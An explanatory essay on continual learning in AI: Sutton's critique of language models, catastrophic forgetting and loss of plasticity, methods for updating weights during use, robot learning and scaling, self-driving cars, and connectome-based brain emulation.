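Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks a system should keep learning while it works, with weights that never stop changing. Animals learn for as long as they live, and he expects machines that do the same to overtake language models, however large those become. He made this case in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, the writer and podcaster who wrote an imaginary debate between a believer in scaling and a skeptic in 2023.

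### A stream of experience

An animal senses something, acts, may get a reward, and then senses something new. For Sutton, intelligence means changing one's actions to get more reward from this stream of experience. He sees knowledge as predictions about the stream, such as what will follow a certain action. The animal can check each prediction against what happens next and correct it immediately.

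Sutton thinks a machine needs four parts to learn like this. A policy chooses actions, and perception works out what situation the machine is in. A model of the world predicts the consequences of actions, and a value function estimates how well things are going. The value function helps with rewards that come late. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece, and then raises its estimate to 70%. The increase rewards the capture immediately, even if the game lasts another hour. This method, which Sutton helped invent, is called temporal difference learning.

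Language models learn from examples of what a person wrote in a given situation. Sutton objects that this teaches them to predict what people would say rather than what will happen. An unexpected reply from a user doesn't change the model's weights. He also says that predicting text is not a goal, because it changes nothing in the world, and that without a goal no answer is better than another. On this view, imitation can't even supply useful prior knowledge, because there is nothing to check that knowledge against.

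Sutton's third argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. No training run can cover what one client likes or how one office numbers its spare parts, so a system has to learn such things while it works. Squirrels learn this way without schooling. Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and he calls language a small veneer on top.

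The argument about goals is much weaker now that developers reward models for correct proofs and working programs. When Patel raised this, Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be calculated, while those of acting in the world have to be learned. But current models also learn about consequences, if only within their current input, when they work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting and watching what changes. The big world hypothesis is harder to answer. It shows that learning has to continue after release, but not that the lessons have to be stored in the weights.

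### Is imitation a good place to start?

Patel replied a few days later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He concedes that companies spend most of a language model's lifetime compute on running it, and that the model learns nothing during that time. But he doesn't think learning by imitation and learning by trial and error are opposites. A network with random weights would almost never find the proof of a hard theorem, so it would get almost no rewards to learn from. Once a network has learned to imitate mathematicians, it succeeds now and then, and it can improve from the rewards it gets.

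Sutton and Patel both use the game of Go as evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none and became stronger. Sutton concludes that human knowledge ends up holding systems back. Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so starting from human games did it no serious harm. He still expects a method that needs no human data to win out eventually, perhaps one that language models help invent. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but says it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculates that this is because researchers get locked into it.

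Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, doubts that squirrels learn from scratch. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) uses a newborn zebra to make the same point Zador makes with foals, that evolution prepared the animal's brain and much of what looks like learning in young animals is really maturation or fine-tuning. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on data from the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from zero. He thinks the resulting systems are less like animals than like ghosts, imperfect copies of what people have written down. Further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay different and still be very useful.

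Karpathy repeated this in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, another interview by Patel. Patel objected that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it can supply only a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining fills the network with facts and, separately, builds the machinery for in-context learning. He would like to remove many of the facts, which he suspects get in the way, and keep the machinery as a "cognitive core".

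Karpathy's comparison works well for in-context learning, but pretraining, unlike evolution, does not favour learners that can go on changing without losing old skills.

The two sides have since moved closer together. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab together, gave an interview in 2026 that Sequoia Capital published as *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Javed says developers can pretrain models as much as they like. He says the big disagreement is that "we don't let them learn after that." The remaining question is what goes wrong if models keep learning after pretraining.

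### Why new lessons damage old ones

The first problem is catastrophic forgetting, which even a network with two weights can show. Suppose the network multiplies each of its two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. It has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and both weights are 1.

1. The network now has to learn to answer 3 to the inputs (1, 0). It answers 1, which is too low.
2. Training changes only the first weight, because the second input is zero and the second weight had no part in the error. The first weight rises to 3.
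3. The network now answers the new question correctly, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 4.

The weights 3 and −1 would have answered both questions correctly. Training did not find them because nothing in the new data showed the damage to the old answer. Pretraining avoids this problem by mixing all subjects together, so when an update harms one subject, the model soon makes errors on it and training corrects them. A model that learns on the job doesn't get this mix, because its lessons come one after another.

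The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep practising the old material, which researchers call replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a language model can write this material itself. They trained a small model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting them, and adding them modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out what the model had learned from the earlier ones. When the model also practised examples of the old tasks, generated by a frozen copy of itself, it forgot nothing.

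The researchers then used the same idea with ordinary text. They minimised

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed data,

where λ sets how strongly the model has to hold on to the past. In the best version, the second term measured how far the model's predictions on the replayed text had moved from those it made before. A model with 205 million weights learned from mathematical text this way and lost very little of its general ability, and its own writing served about as well as its real training data. A version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with almost no loss on three tests of general knowledge.

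Some apparent forgetting is not a loss of knowledge at all. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. The model's recall of the other set collapsed, partly came back although the model never saw those people again, and then slowly declined for good. The representations of all the facts have some structure in common, so the new lessons at first push them all the same way:

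shift of each old fact ≈ −α × average error on the new facts,

where α is the strength of the common structure. The old facts keep their positions relative to each other, but the shift makes the model favour the new answers. It shrinks again once the model has learned the new facts individually. By removing a single direction from each weight update, Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model. The slow decline is different, because there the facts drift apart from each other and the damage is real.

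The way a model learns also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught language models mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, either by having them imitate given answers or by rewarding correct ones. At the same level of new skill, the rewarded models kept far more of their old abilities. Models forgot more when their probabilities for answers to the new task moved further from their starting values. A model that learns from rewards practises on answers it already gives sometimes, so it tends to find a solution close to its old behaviour, whereas imitating someone else's answers can move it further away.

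This somewhat supports Sutton's preference for trial and error. But in a simplified task, Shenfeld and colleagues could work out which correct answers were closest to the model's old behaviour, and training the model to imitate those answers caused even less forgetting than training it with rewards. Staying close to the old behaviour is evidently what protects old skills, and rewards are only one way to do that.

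### Why a network stops learning

The second problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. This can be a problem even when the network doesn't need to remember its old tasks. The standard demonstration comes from Sutton's own group at the University of Alberta.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. There are about half a million possible pairs, so a network can keep getting new tasks that are on average as hard as the old ones. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. On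 the early tasks, networks reached up to 88% correct. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse.

The decline also appeared in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The researchers changed the floor's friction every two million steps, and after the first change the robot walked worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

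The measurements suggest how this happens. A new network starts with small random weights, so its units respond to many different things, and training can pick out and strengthen the useful responses. As training continues, the weights grow and the units become more alike, so the network gradually loses this variety. Some units go dormant, meaning they hardly respond to anything, and a unit that never responds gets no correction that could revive it.

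Continual backpropagation, the group's remedy, puts some of the variety back. At every step it does the following:

1. It adjusts all the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
2. It updates a usefulness score for each hidden unit: new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Among units that have existed for long enough, it finds those with the lowest scores.
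4. It resets a tiny fraction of them, giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero.

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it can't disturb what the network already does. The zero weights also give it a score of zero, so the algorithm would reset it again at once if it weren't protected for a while. Resets are rare. In one experiment, the algorithm reset about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

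With this change, networks kept learning well through thousands of ImageNet tasks, and the robot on constant friction kept improving. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning requires a random element in addition to backpropagation. Their results are a little less clear, because ordinary weight decay also let a network keep improving for at least 5,000 image tasks. Weight decay worked less well for the robot, whose weights became too small for it to settle on a good way of walking.

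The paper does not solve forgetting. The researchers never tested the ImageNet networks on earlier tasks, and in another experiment, where the number of categories grew, they deliberately kept training on the old ones. Sutton still told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, which the network would learn to set. Most weights would then hardly change when a new example arrives, and only the right ones would change much. This might well work, but he and Javed spoke of it as something they hope to achieve in the next couple of years.

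### Does size cure either problem?

Larger networks generally forget less, and this seems to be mainly because they have more spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per weight. They trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight, which nearly filled its capacity. After that, it could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, even with replay. Another model, trained on only 20 tokens per weight, improved its Spanish without losing English. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, but replay helped much more than size did. Companies that train small models on thousands of tokens per weight are probably making them worse at learning later.

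Other evidence on size is mixed. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites a finding that larger size helps only pretrained networks. Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same trade-off between new and old skills in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Researchers also disagree about what a well-known study by Yun Luo and colleagues found. *RL's Razor* cites it as evidence that larger models are more robust, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists it as showing that forgetting gets worse with size.

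For loss of plasticity there is a scaling law. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. At first the larger models got better at this, because knowing other languages helped. Every model eventually began to get worse, and the larger ones did so later:

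T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269.

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. A model ten times as large goes through 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for 7 billion weights.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent the problem. This is true in principle, but their formula suggests that scale could delay it for a very long time in practice. A billion-weight model that learned from a million tokens a day would take about 5,000 years to get through 1.8 trillion. A trillion-weight model could train on about 540 trillion tokens before its decline began, if the formula still holds for a model 3,000 times larger than any they tested.

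The number of tokens may also be the wrong measure of how long a network can keep learning. The simulated robot lost its ability to learn after a few million steps on an unchanging floor, so networks may lose this ability much faster through trial and error than through training on text. The causes are also unclear. In one language model, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant, but the model with 12 million weights kept getting worse at learning with no further rise in dormant units.

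Forgetting therefore looks like the more urgent problem for a language model that learns while in use. It can begin with the first new thing the model learns, and making the model larger reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

### Ways to update weights during use

Test-time training trains a model on whatever the user supplies. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the principle with a language model that has no attention layers and so sees only one token at a time. After each token of the user's document, the model adjusts its weights by the same rule as in pretraining. By the end, the weights hold some memory of the document, which the model could not have without these updates.

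The method requires a lot of computation in a full-sized model. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating all the weights once on a long document takes as much computation as generating text 1.2 times as long, or 120,000 tokens for a 100,000-token document. Changing all the weights also makes the model's stored record of the document out of date. The paper therefore updates only the weights that form queries, the part of attention that determines which stored information the model uses, because changing these leaves the record valid. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead reduces computation by calculating the weight change directly from values the model has already produced while reading.

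The full method requires too much computation to run while a user is waiting, but the amount would be modest for an update that runs once a night. The larger limitation is that these methods are mostly used to handle one long input. If the system returns to its original weights for the next document, it will still have lost Monday's part numbers by Tuesday.

Another approach lets the model write its own study notes and then train on them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model called SEAL reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", made up of training text and sometimes training settings. A standard procedure then uses the self-edit to update the model's weights. The model answers questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning trains it to write more of the kinds of self-edits that led to better answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and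 SEAL's notes worked better than notes by GPT-4.1, a more powerful model. The system learns how to study, much as Harlow's monkeys learned how to approach a puzzle, but it still answers more than half the questions wrong after studying the text.

Nested learning, which Behrouz and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the structure of the network. It adds layers that update at different rates, all slower than constantly changing attention but faster than frozen weights. A lesson can then move gradually from fast, fragile storage into slow storage that later lessons hardly change. This directly addresses the conflict between learning quickly and remembering for long, but designers have to build it into a network and can't simply switch it on in an existing one.

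Some companies already update models that are in use. The programming tool Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the user's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Javed counts Tab and Composer, another of Cursor's models, as real continual learning. But he objects that the company pools data from thousands or millions of users to make one update to a model they all share, so someone who wants to teach the system a habit of their own has to compete with everybody else. He says that updating on one person's examples alone would badly damage the model's existing knowledge.

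### Patel's forecast of the next method

In June 2026 Patel returned to the subject in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says the leading companies are betting that reinforcement learning on millions of checkable tasks will produce general ability. He thinks this approach is limited because it requires tasks that a thousand copies of a model can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point. Programming problems can be repeated this way, but winning an election or building a business can't. Models have to learn such skills from scarce real-world experience, most of which companies currently discard.

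Patel also explains why the input can't keep growing. A Llama model with 70 billion weights stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its input as it reads. In pretraining, the same model keeps about 0.075 bits per token (70 billion weights of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion tokens). The first figure is about 35 million times the second. This would help explain why models learn so well from their current input and so slowly in training, and why nobody can store a year's work the way a model stores its input.

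Patel favours on-policy self-distillation. After a week's work, one copy of a model has the whole week in its input, and another copy has the same weights but no record of the week. The second copy attempts a task, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those the first copy would give. This puts the week's lessons, but not the transcript, into the second copy's weights. The method needs no outside judge, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. By Shenfeld's argument, it should also limit forgetting, because the learner trains on its own answers and its teacher is a version of itself. The idea is promising, but Patel reports no measurements.

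He also makes a more speculative proposal, which he calls dreaming. The model would build simulations of the situations it meets at work and practise in them, as EfficientZero does with Atari games. Extra compute would then directly replace scarce experience. Sutton and Javed also want agents to practise in simulations the agents build themselves. But Sutton calls synthetic data from human-built simulators "a big mistake", because the world is much richer than any simulation. A dreaming model would have the same problem unless it kept correcting its simulations against what happened in the world.

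Patel imagines such a system at the end of 2027, which is a considerable change of mind. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he wrote in June 2025 that nobody would solve the problem within the next few years.

Others doubt that the weights need to change. Responding to Patel's earlier writing, the newsletter Interconnects argued that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", which better handling of notes and records would solve. The best models have recently improved at learning a board game from their own notes, which supports this view. Patel answers that notes can't pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong, and hands the page to the next beginner.

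Testing also gives companies a reason to keep weights frozen. A model that changes every night soon differs from the one they tested before release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that some AI safety research assumes frozen weights. Sutton sees a related danger in machines sharing what they have learned, because knowledge from another copy could corrupt the mind that receives it.

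### Extensions or a new design?

Most of these methods extend current systems. Replay, self-written training data and self-distillation keep the transformer, its pretrained weights and backpropagation, so a developer could try them on an existing model. Continual backpropagation adds only a few lines to the usual procedure. But Javed thinks his and Sutton's full method would require training a new model from scratch, because the model has to learn how to adjust each weight along with everything else. Nested learning also needs a new network, though one built from familiar parts.

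Sutton's larger plan is a new design for an agent that forms concepts from its own experience, uses them to build a model of the world, and plans with that model. EfficientZero already learns a model and plans with it, so Sutton's claim that the field has no example of such a system is too strong. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on concepts the system discovered itself. Getting a language model to learn on the job does not require finishing this plan first.

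Even a modest extension could give a model a different kind of learning curve. A frozen model's weights are no better after a million working days than after one. A method that let them improve steadily without harming old skills would produce a curve that a larger model with frozen weights could never match. Compute would still matter a great deal, because larger models have more room for new lessons, and replay, self-distillation and dreaming all use computation to learn more from limited experience.

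Learning from one user is the hardest part. Cursor has hundreds of millions of requests a day to learn from, while a single office might provide a few dozen examples of its numbering scheme. None of the experiments described here had a large model learn many different things from one stream of work over months and then tested both whether it had retained the first things and whether it learned the last ones just as quickly.

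## Robots and self-driving cars

Machines are furthest behind animals in the physical world. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could already play draughts or take an intelligence test about as well as an adult, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now use the term Moravec's paradox for the pattern that what animals find easy has been hard for machines, and often the reverse. Moravec thought this was because natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not yet very good at it.

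In late 2026, AI systems produce new mathematics, but a robot that folds towels is still news. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. The company says it succeeded 99.5% of the time, with 68% of a human worker's output. One home robot, Neo, does chores while a person steers it through a virtual reality headset. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that outsiders mostly have to judge robots from companies' videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

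### How far the paradox still holds

In a February report for Epoch AI, *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked beyond the videos and rated the best available robots on 14 tasks.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | picking varied items in a warehouse; inspection under water |
| Pilot projects | delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the lab | sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
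| Serious limits even in the lab | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Only fragments shown | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do real work in all three navigation tasks (underwater inspection, food delivery and carrying people) but in only one of the other eleven tasks. Rivière and Denain think navigation is easier mainly because small errors rarely matter. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Warehouse picking succeeds more than 99% of the time because companies can design the warehouse around the robot, which isn't possible in a home, where things change every day.

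Robots have become better at navigating than at handling objects, which doesn't fit Moravec's explanation very well. If older skills are harder to reproduce, navigation should have been the harder problem, because animals have been navigating for about half a billion years and hands are much newer. The comparison slightly favors robots, since they can use wheels, maps and satellite positioning, and delivery robots still sometimes get stuck in the road. But the paradox no longer applies to everything animals do easily. It holds best for handling unfamiliar things in unfamiliar places.

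Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, which means applying learned skills to new tasks and settings. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but speed matters less because a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers have tuned for one task in one setting. For example, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence unlocks a door by turning the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it trained on that lock.

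The same company has some of the best evidence of transfer. Its π0.5 model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though often not on the first try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Towels are much easier to fold because they are all alike. Gobano's result was only a small advance, because by February a robot from Dyna Robotics had folded napkins for 24 hours with 99.4% success, at about 60% of human speed.

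Moravec's paradox may also have a simpler cause, a lack of data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard to grip a glass. If that is the main problem, robots should improve as they get more data.

### Variety counts for more than repetition

Robots learn many of their skills by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, or does the task with a handheld gripper, and a network learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an analysis of 327 papers. It found that robots usually get better along a power law as developers add training data, weights or computing power, and that the gains are steeper than those of language models on language tasks. But the survey notes that controlled studies are rare, and researchers are probably more likely to publish experiments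 in which scaling worked.

The survey describes a controlled study in which Lin and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations separately from the number of places and objects. Robots handled new places and objects better as training included more of both, with performance improving roughly as a power law. Extra demonstrations in places already covered eventually stopped helping. Using these findings, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks, in new places and with unfamiliar objects. However, each trained network could do only one task.

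*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) gives figures for the effect of variety. The researchers trained 76 networks to throw away rubbish or fetch drinks, with a box in the image marking the object to handle. The gap between a robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as

gap ∝ (number of training objects)^−0.76

for one task, and with an exponent of −0.72 for the other. Doubling the number of objects therefore removed about 40% of the gap, and cutting it to a tenth would take 20 to 25 times as many objects. For language models, cutting the data term to a tenth took 540 times as much text. The two measures are too different for a direct comparison, and the robot results also bend away from a pure power law, but new objects do seem to be worth a lot.

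Practising with too little variety can even do harm. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), robots that practised with one or four objects got worse at handling unfamiliar objects, while robots that practised with eight got better. Practice in many scenes helped most in new scenes, and practice with many objects helped most with new objects. Similarly, monkeys trained on only six discriminations did no better at new puzzles.

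### Learning from films of people

Robot demonstrations are slow to collect, so some start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a network on 20,854 hours of film from the wearer's point of view. Software estimated how the wearer's hands moved, and the network learned to predict those movements. When the team varied the amount of film from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the error on new film closely followed

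L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D.

The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D must be in thousands of hours. In those units, each doubling of D lowers the error by about 0.002, from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The line would reach zero error at about 3 million hours, so it has to flatten before then.

After further training on up to 100 robot demonstrations per task, the robots' average score on five tasks, such as moving liquid with a syringe, also rose from 0.30 to 0.71, where 1 means complete success. These tests used a robot hand much like a human one. Film also helped a robot with three-fingered hands, but *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists as an open question whether the method works equally well for hands very unlike ours.

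The EgoScale team also taught a robot to fold a shirt with a single robot demonstration, and it scored 0.88. The robot also trained on 100 human demonstrations of the same task, so its learning only resembles the one-trial learning of animals. Before this training, it had learned from the 20,000 hours of film and from 54 hours of people and robots doing 344 other tasks, some of which involved folding. Without either of these earlier stages, it failed.

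Training robots on video seems especially useful when conditions change. In *HumanScale* (2026), robots first trained on video succeeded at three tasks 92.5% of the time in familiar conditions and 90.0% in unfamiliar ones. Robots without this training did far worse in the unfamiliar conditions.

In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video, which the company equates to 170 years of waking experience. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, versions trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, then on some robot data, succeeded at 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% of attempts on 14 tasks. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the versions trained on up to 100,000 hours never succeeded, while the million-hour version succeeded 90% of the time. The underlying improvement may have been more gradual, because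 an attempt counts only if every step succeeds, and a robot can get steadily better at each step long before it first opens the lock.

Dyna stresses that its curve has no plateau, but the curve is very flat. gmagazine gives the company's fitted formula for the error on robot data that the model had not trained on:

error = 0.306 × D^−0.0713.

By this formula, halving the error would take about 17,000 times as much film. More film will probably keep helping, but the curve suggests that film alone is unlikely to make robots as adaptable as animals.

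These curves all measure what a robot can do when it starts work. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they do not describe a robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skill. Some robots can adapt on the spot. Rivière and Denain mention a SkildAI system that copes with jammed motors and missing limbs, but this kind of adaptation is different from getting better at walking over time.

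### Planning with a learned model of the world

A robot that learns by imitation goes straight from what it sees to what it does. A robot with a world model predicts what each possible movement would lead to and picks the best. LeCun has long argued for this approach, and he is one of the researchers behind Meta's V-JEPA 2. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how it works:

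1. A network watches more than a million hours of internet video with parts of the picture hidden, and learns to predict what is missing. It predicts an abstract summary rather than the pixels, so it can ignore details such as the position of every blade of grass.
2. The researchers freeze this network and train a second one on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of how the arm moved. The second network learns how each movement changes the summary. It gets no rewards, and nobody tells it what the arm was trying to do or whether it succeeded.
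3. A person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The model imagines the results of 800 possible movements, keeps the most promising, tries variations on them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planning starts again.

The best movement *a* is the one that minimises

|P(*z*, *s*, *a*) − *z*_goal|,

where *z* is the summary of the current picture, *s* is the arm's position, P is the model's prediction and *z*_goal is the summary of the goal picture. Nothing in this formula is specific to cups or boxes. The robot doesn't need to have practised with an object, as long as the model can predict roughly what will happen when the gripper closes on something of that shape.

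Assran and colleagues tested the model in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitation.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
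| Pick up a cup and put it in place | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it in place | 65% | 10% |

The robot was better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, probably because the researchers also gave it pictures of two intermediate stages in the longer task. They tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well, and the robot needed 16 seconds to plan each movement. Sixty-two hours is still very little robot experience for such results, though the system first trained on a million hours of video.

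In October 2026 Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled the method up. They used 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot and trained models with up to 8 billion weights. The prediction error followed

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is the training compute and E is the error that would remain however much compute they used. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights correctly predicted the errors of the larger ones. But the room for improvement is almost used up. By the fitted constants for real robots, more compute could remove only two or three per cent of the largest model's remaining error. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably take more data, and more varied data, rather than just more weights.

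In simulated kitchens, new skills appeared at different amounts of training compute. Moving the arm to a position took about 10^20 FLOP, and doing so while holding an object took 3 × 10^20. Avoiding an obstacle took about 10^21, and pushing an object towards a target took about 10^22. By the middle estimate, learning to push an object took more than 150 mouse lifetimes of computing.

Some of these skills required changes to the training as well as more compute. At first, smaller models often beat larger ones at getting around the obstacle. The models had practised predicting only two steps ahead on their own, which is too few for a detour. The robots' results rose steadily with compute only after Zholus and colleagues extended this practice to ten steps and added sharper images.

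On a real robot, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and put them in place in 27%. The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2's, but this time the robot got only a picture of the final result. π0.5 succeeded at pick-and-place 53% of the time but never at lifting. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5's training data contained too few instructions with words like "lift". Imitation seems to work better than planning when examples are plentiful but worse when they are scarce.

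### Fifty hours and 200 million miles

Self-driving cars are the main exception among robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes them as being in mass use, with promising early safety records. But they have had far more practice than a learner driver in Florida, who does 50 supervised hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million road miles would take 6.7 million hours, or about 760 years of driving day and night. Transformer adds that the cars have also driven billions of miles in simulation.

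The learner also has experience from outside the car. Dyna estimates that a million hours is 170 years of waking life, and by that estimate a sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 94,000 hours. The table shows how much including these hours changes the comparison, using 2 billion miles as a cautious figure for the simulated driving.

| What counts as the learner's experience | Waymo's road miles only | With 2 billion simulated miles |
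|---|---|---|
| 50 supervised hours | 130,000 times as much | 1.5 million times as much |
| All waking hours up to age 16 | 70 times as much | 780 times as much |

The first row makes the cars look worse than they should, because before their first lesson, teenagers already know how to judge distances, what pedestrians tend to do, and that a child may run after a ball. The second row probably makes the cars look too good, because most of a childhood teaches nothing useful about driving. Neither row includes innate priors.

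Many of Waymo's miles were ordinary trips by cars that could already drive. The cars also share what they learn, so the company has to gather the experience only once, whereas every teenager has to practice for 50 hours.

New drivers and self-driving cars also have to meet different standards. Fifty hours of practice is enough for a person to pass a driving test, but new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. People accept this, yet they expect a self-driving car to be at least as safe as an average driver from the start. In the United States, people drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no more deadly than that, a company would need about three times as many miles, or 240 million, without a death, however quickly the cars had learned to drive.

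A fairer test of learning would be to move an experienced human driver and a trained self-driving car to a new city, and measure how many more miles each needs before it drives as well there as it did at home. Most people need a few days at most. A company expanding to new cities could measure this for its cars.

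## Attempts to copy animal brains

A mouse can adapt to a strange house without being retrained. One way to give machines this adaptability would be to copy a brain that already has it. A faithful enough copy would learn as the animal does, even if nobody understood why.

Copying an animal's brain starts with a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices a few dozen nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7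 billion. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on copying brains, so progress may be slow partly because so few people work on it.

### What the map leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses one neuron makes onto another. It does not show how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. In *Connectomes*, a September review, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) add that it also leaves out chemical signals that change how whole circuits work, electrical connections between neurons, and the animal's state. They consider connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a brain.

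One such gap stopped a simulated fly from jumping. In an emergency, a living fly takes off when a neuron called the giant fibre excites the motor neuron for the jump. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, found that this signal did not get through in their model. The map showed only 13 chemical synapses in total between the left and right giant fibres and the jump motor neurons, and it lacked the electrical connections that a real fly also has there. The signal got through once the researchers added the electrical connections by hand.

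A connectome records one animal's neural connections at its death. For learning, its most serious omission is the rule by which synapses change. It resembles a rough printout of a trained network's weights without the training program.

### The worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neural wiring, in 1986 after some 15 years of tracing neurons by hand. There is still no working copy, which suggests that behaviour does not follow from wiring in any simple way.

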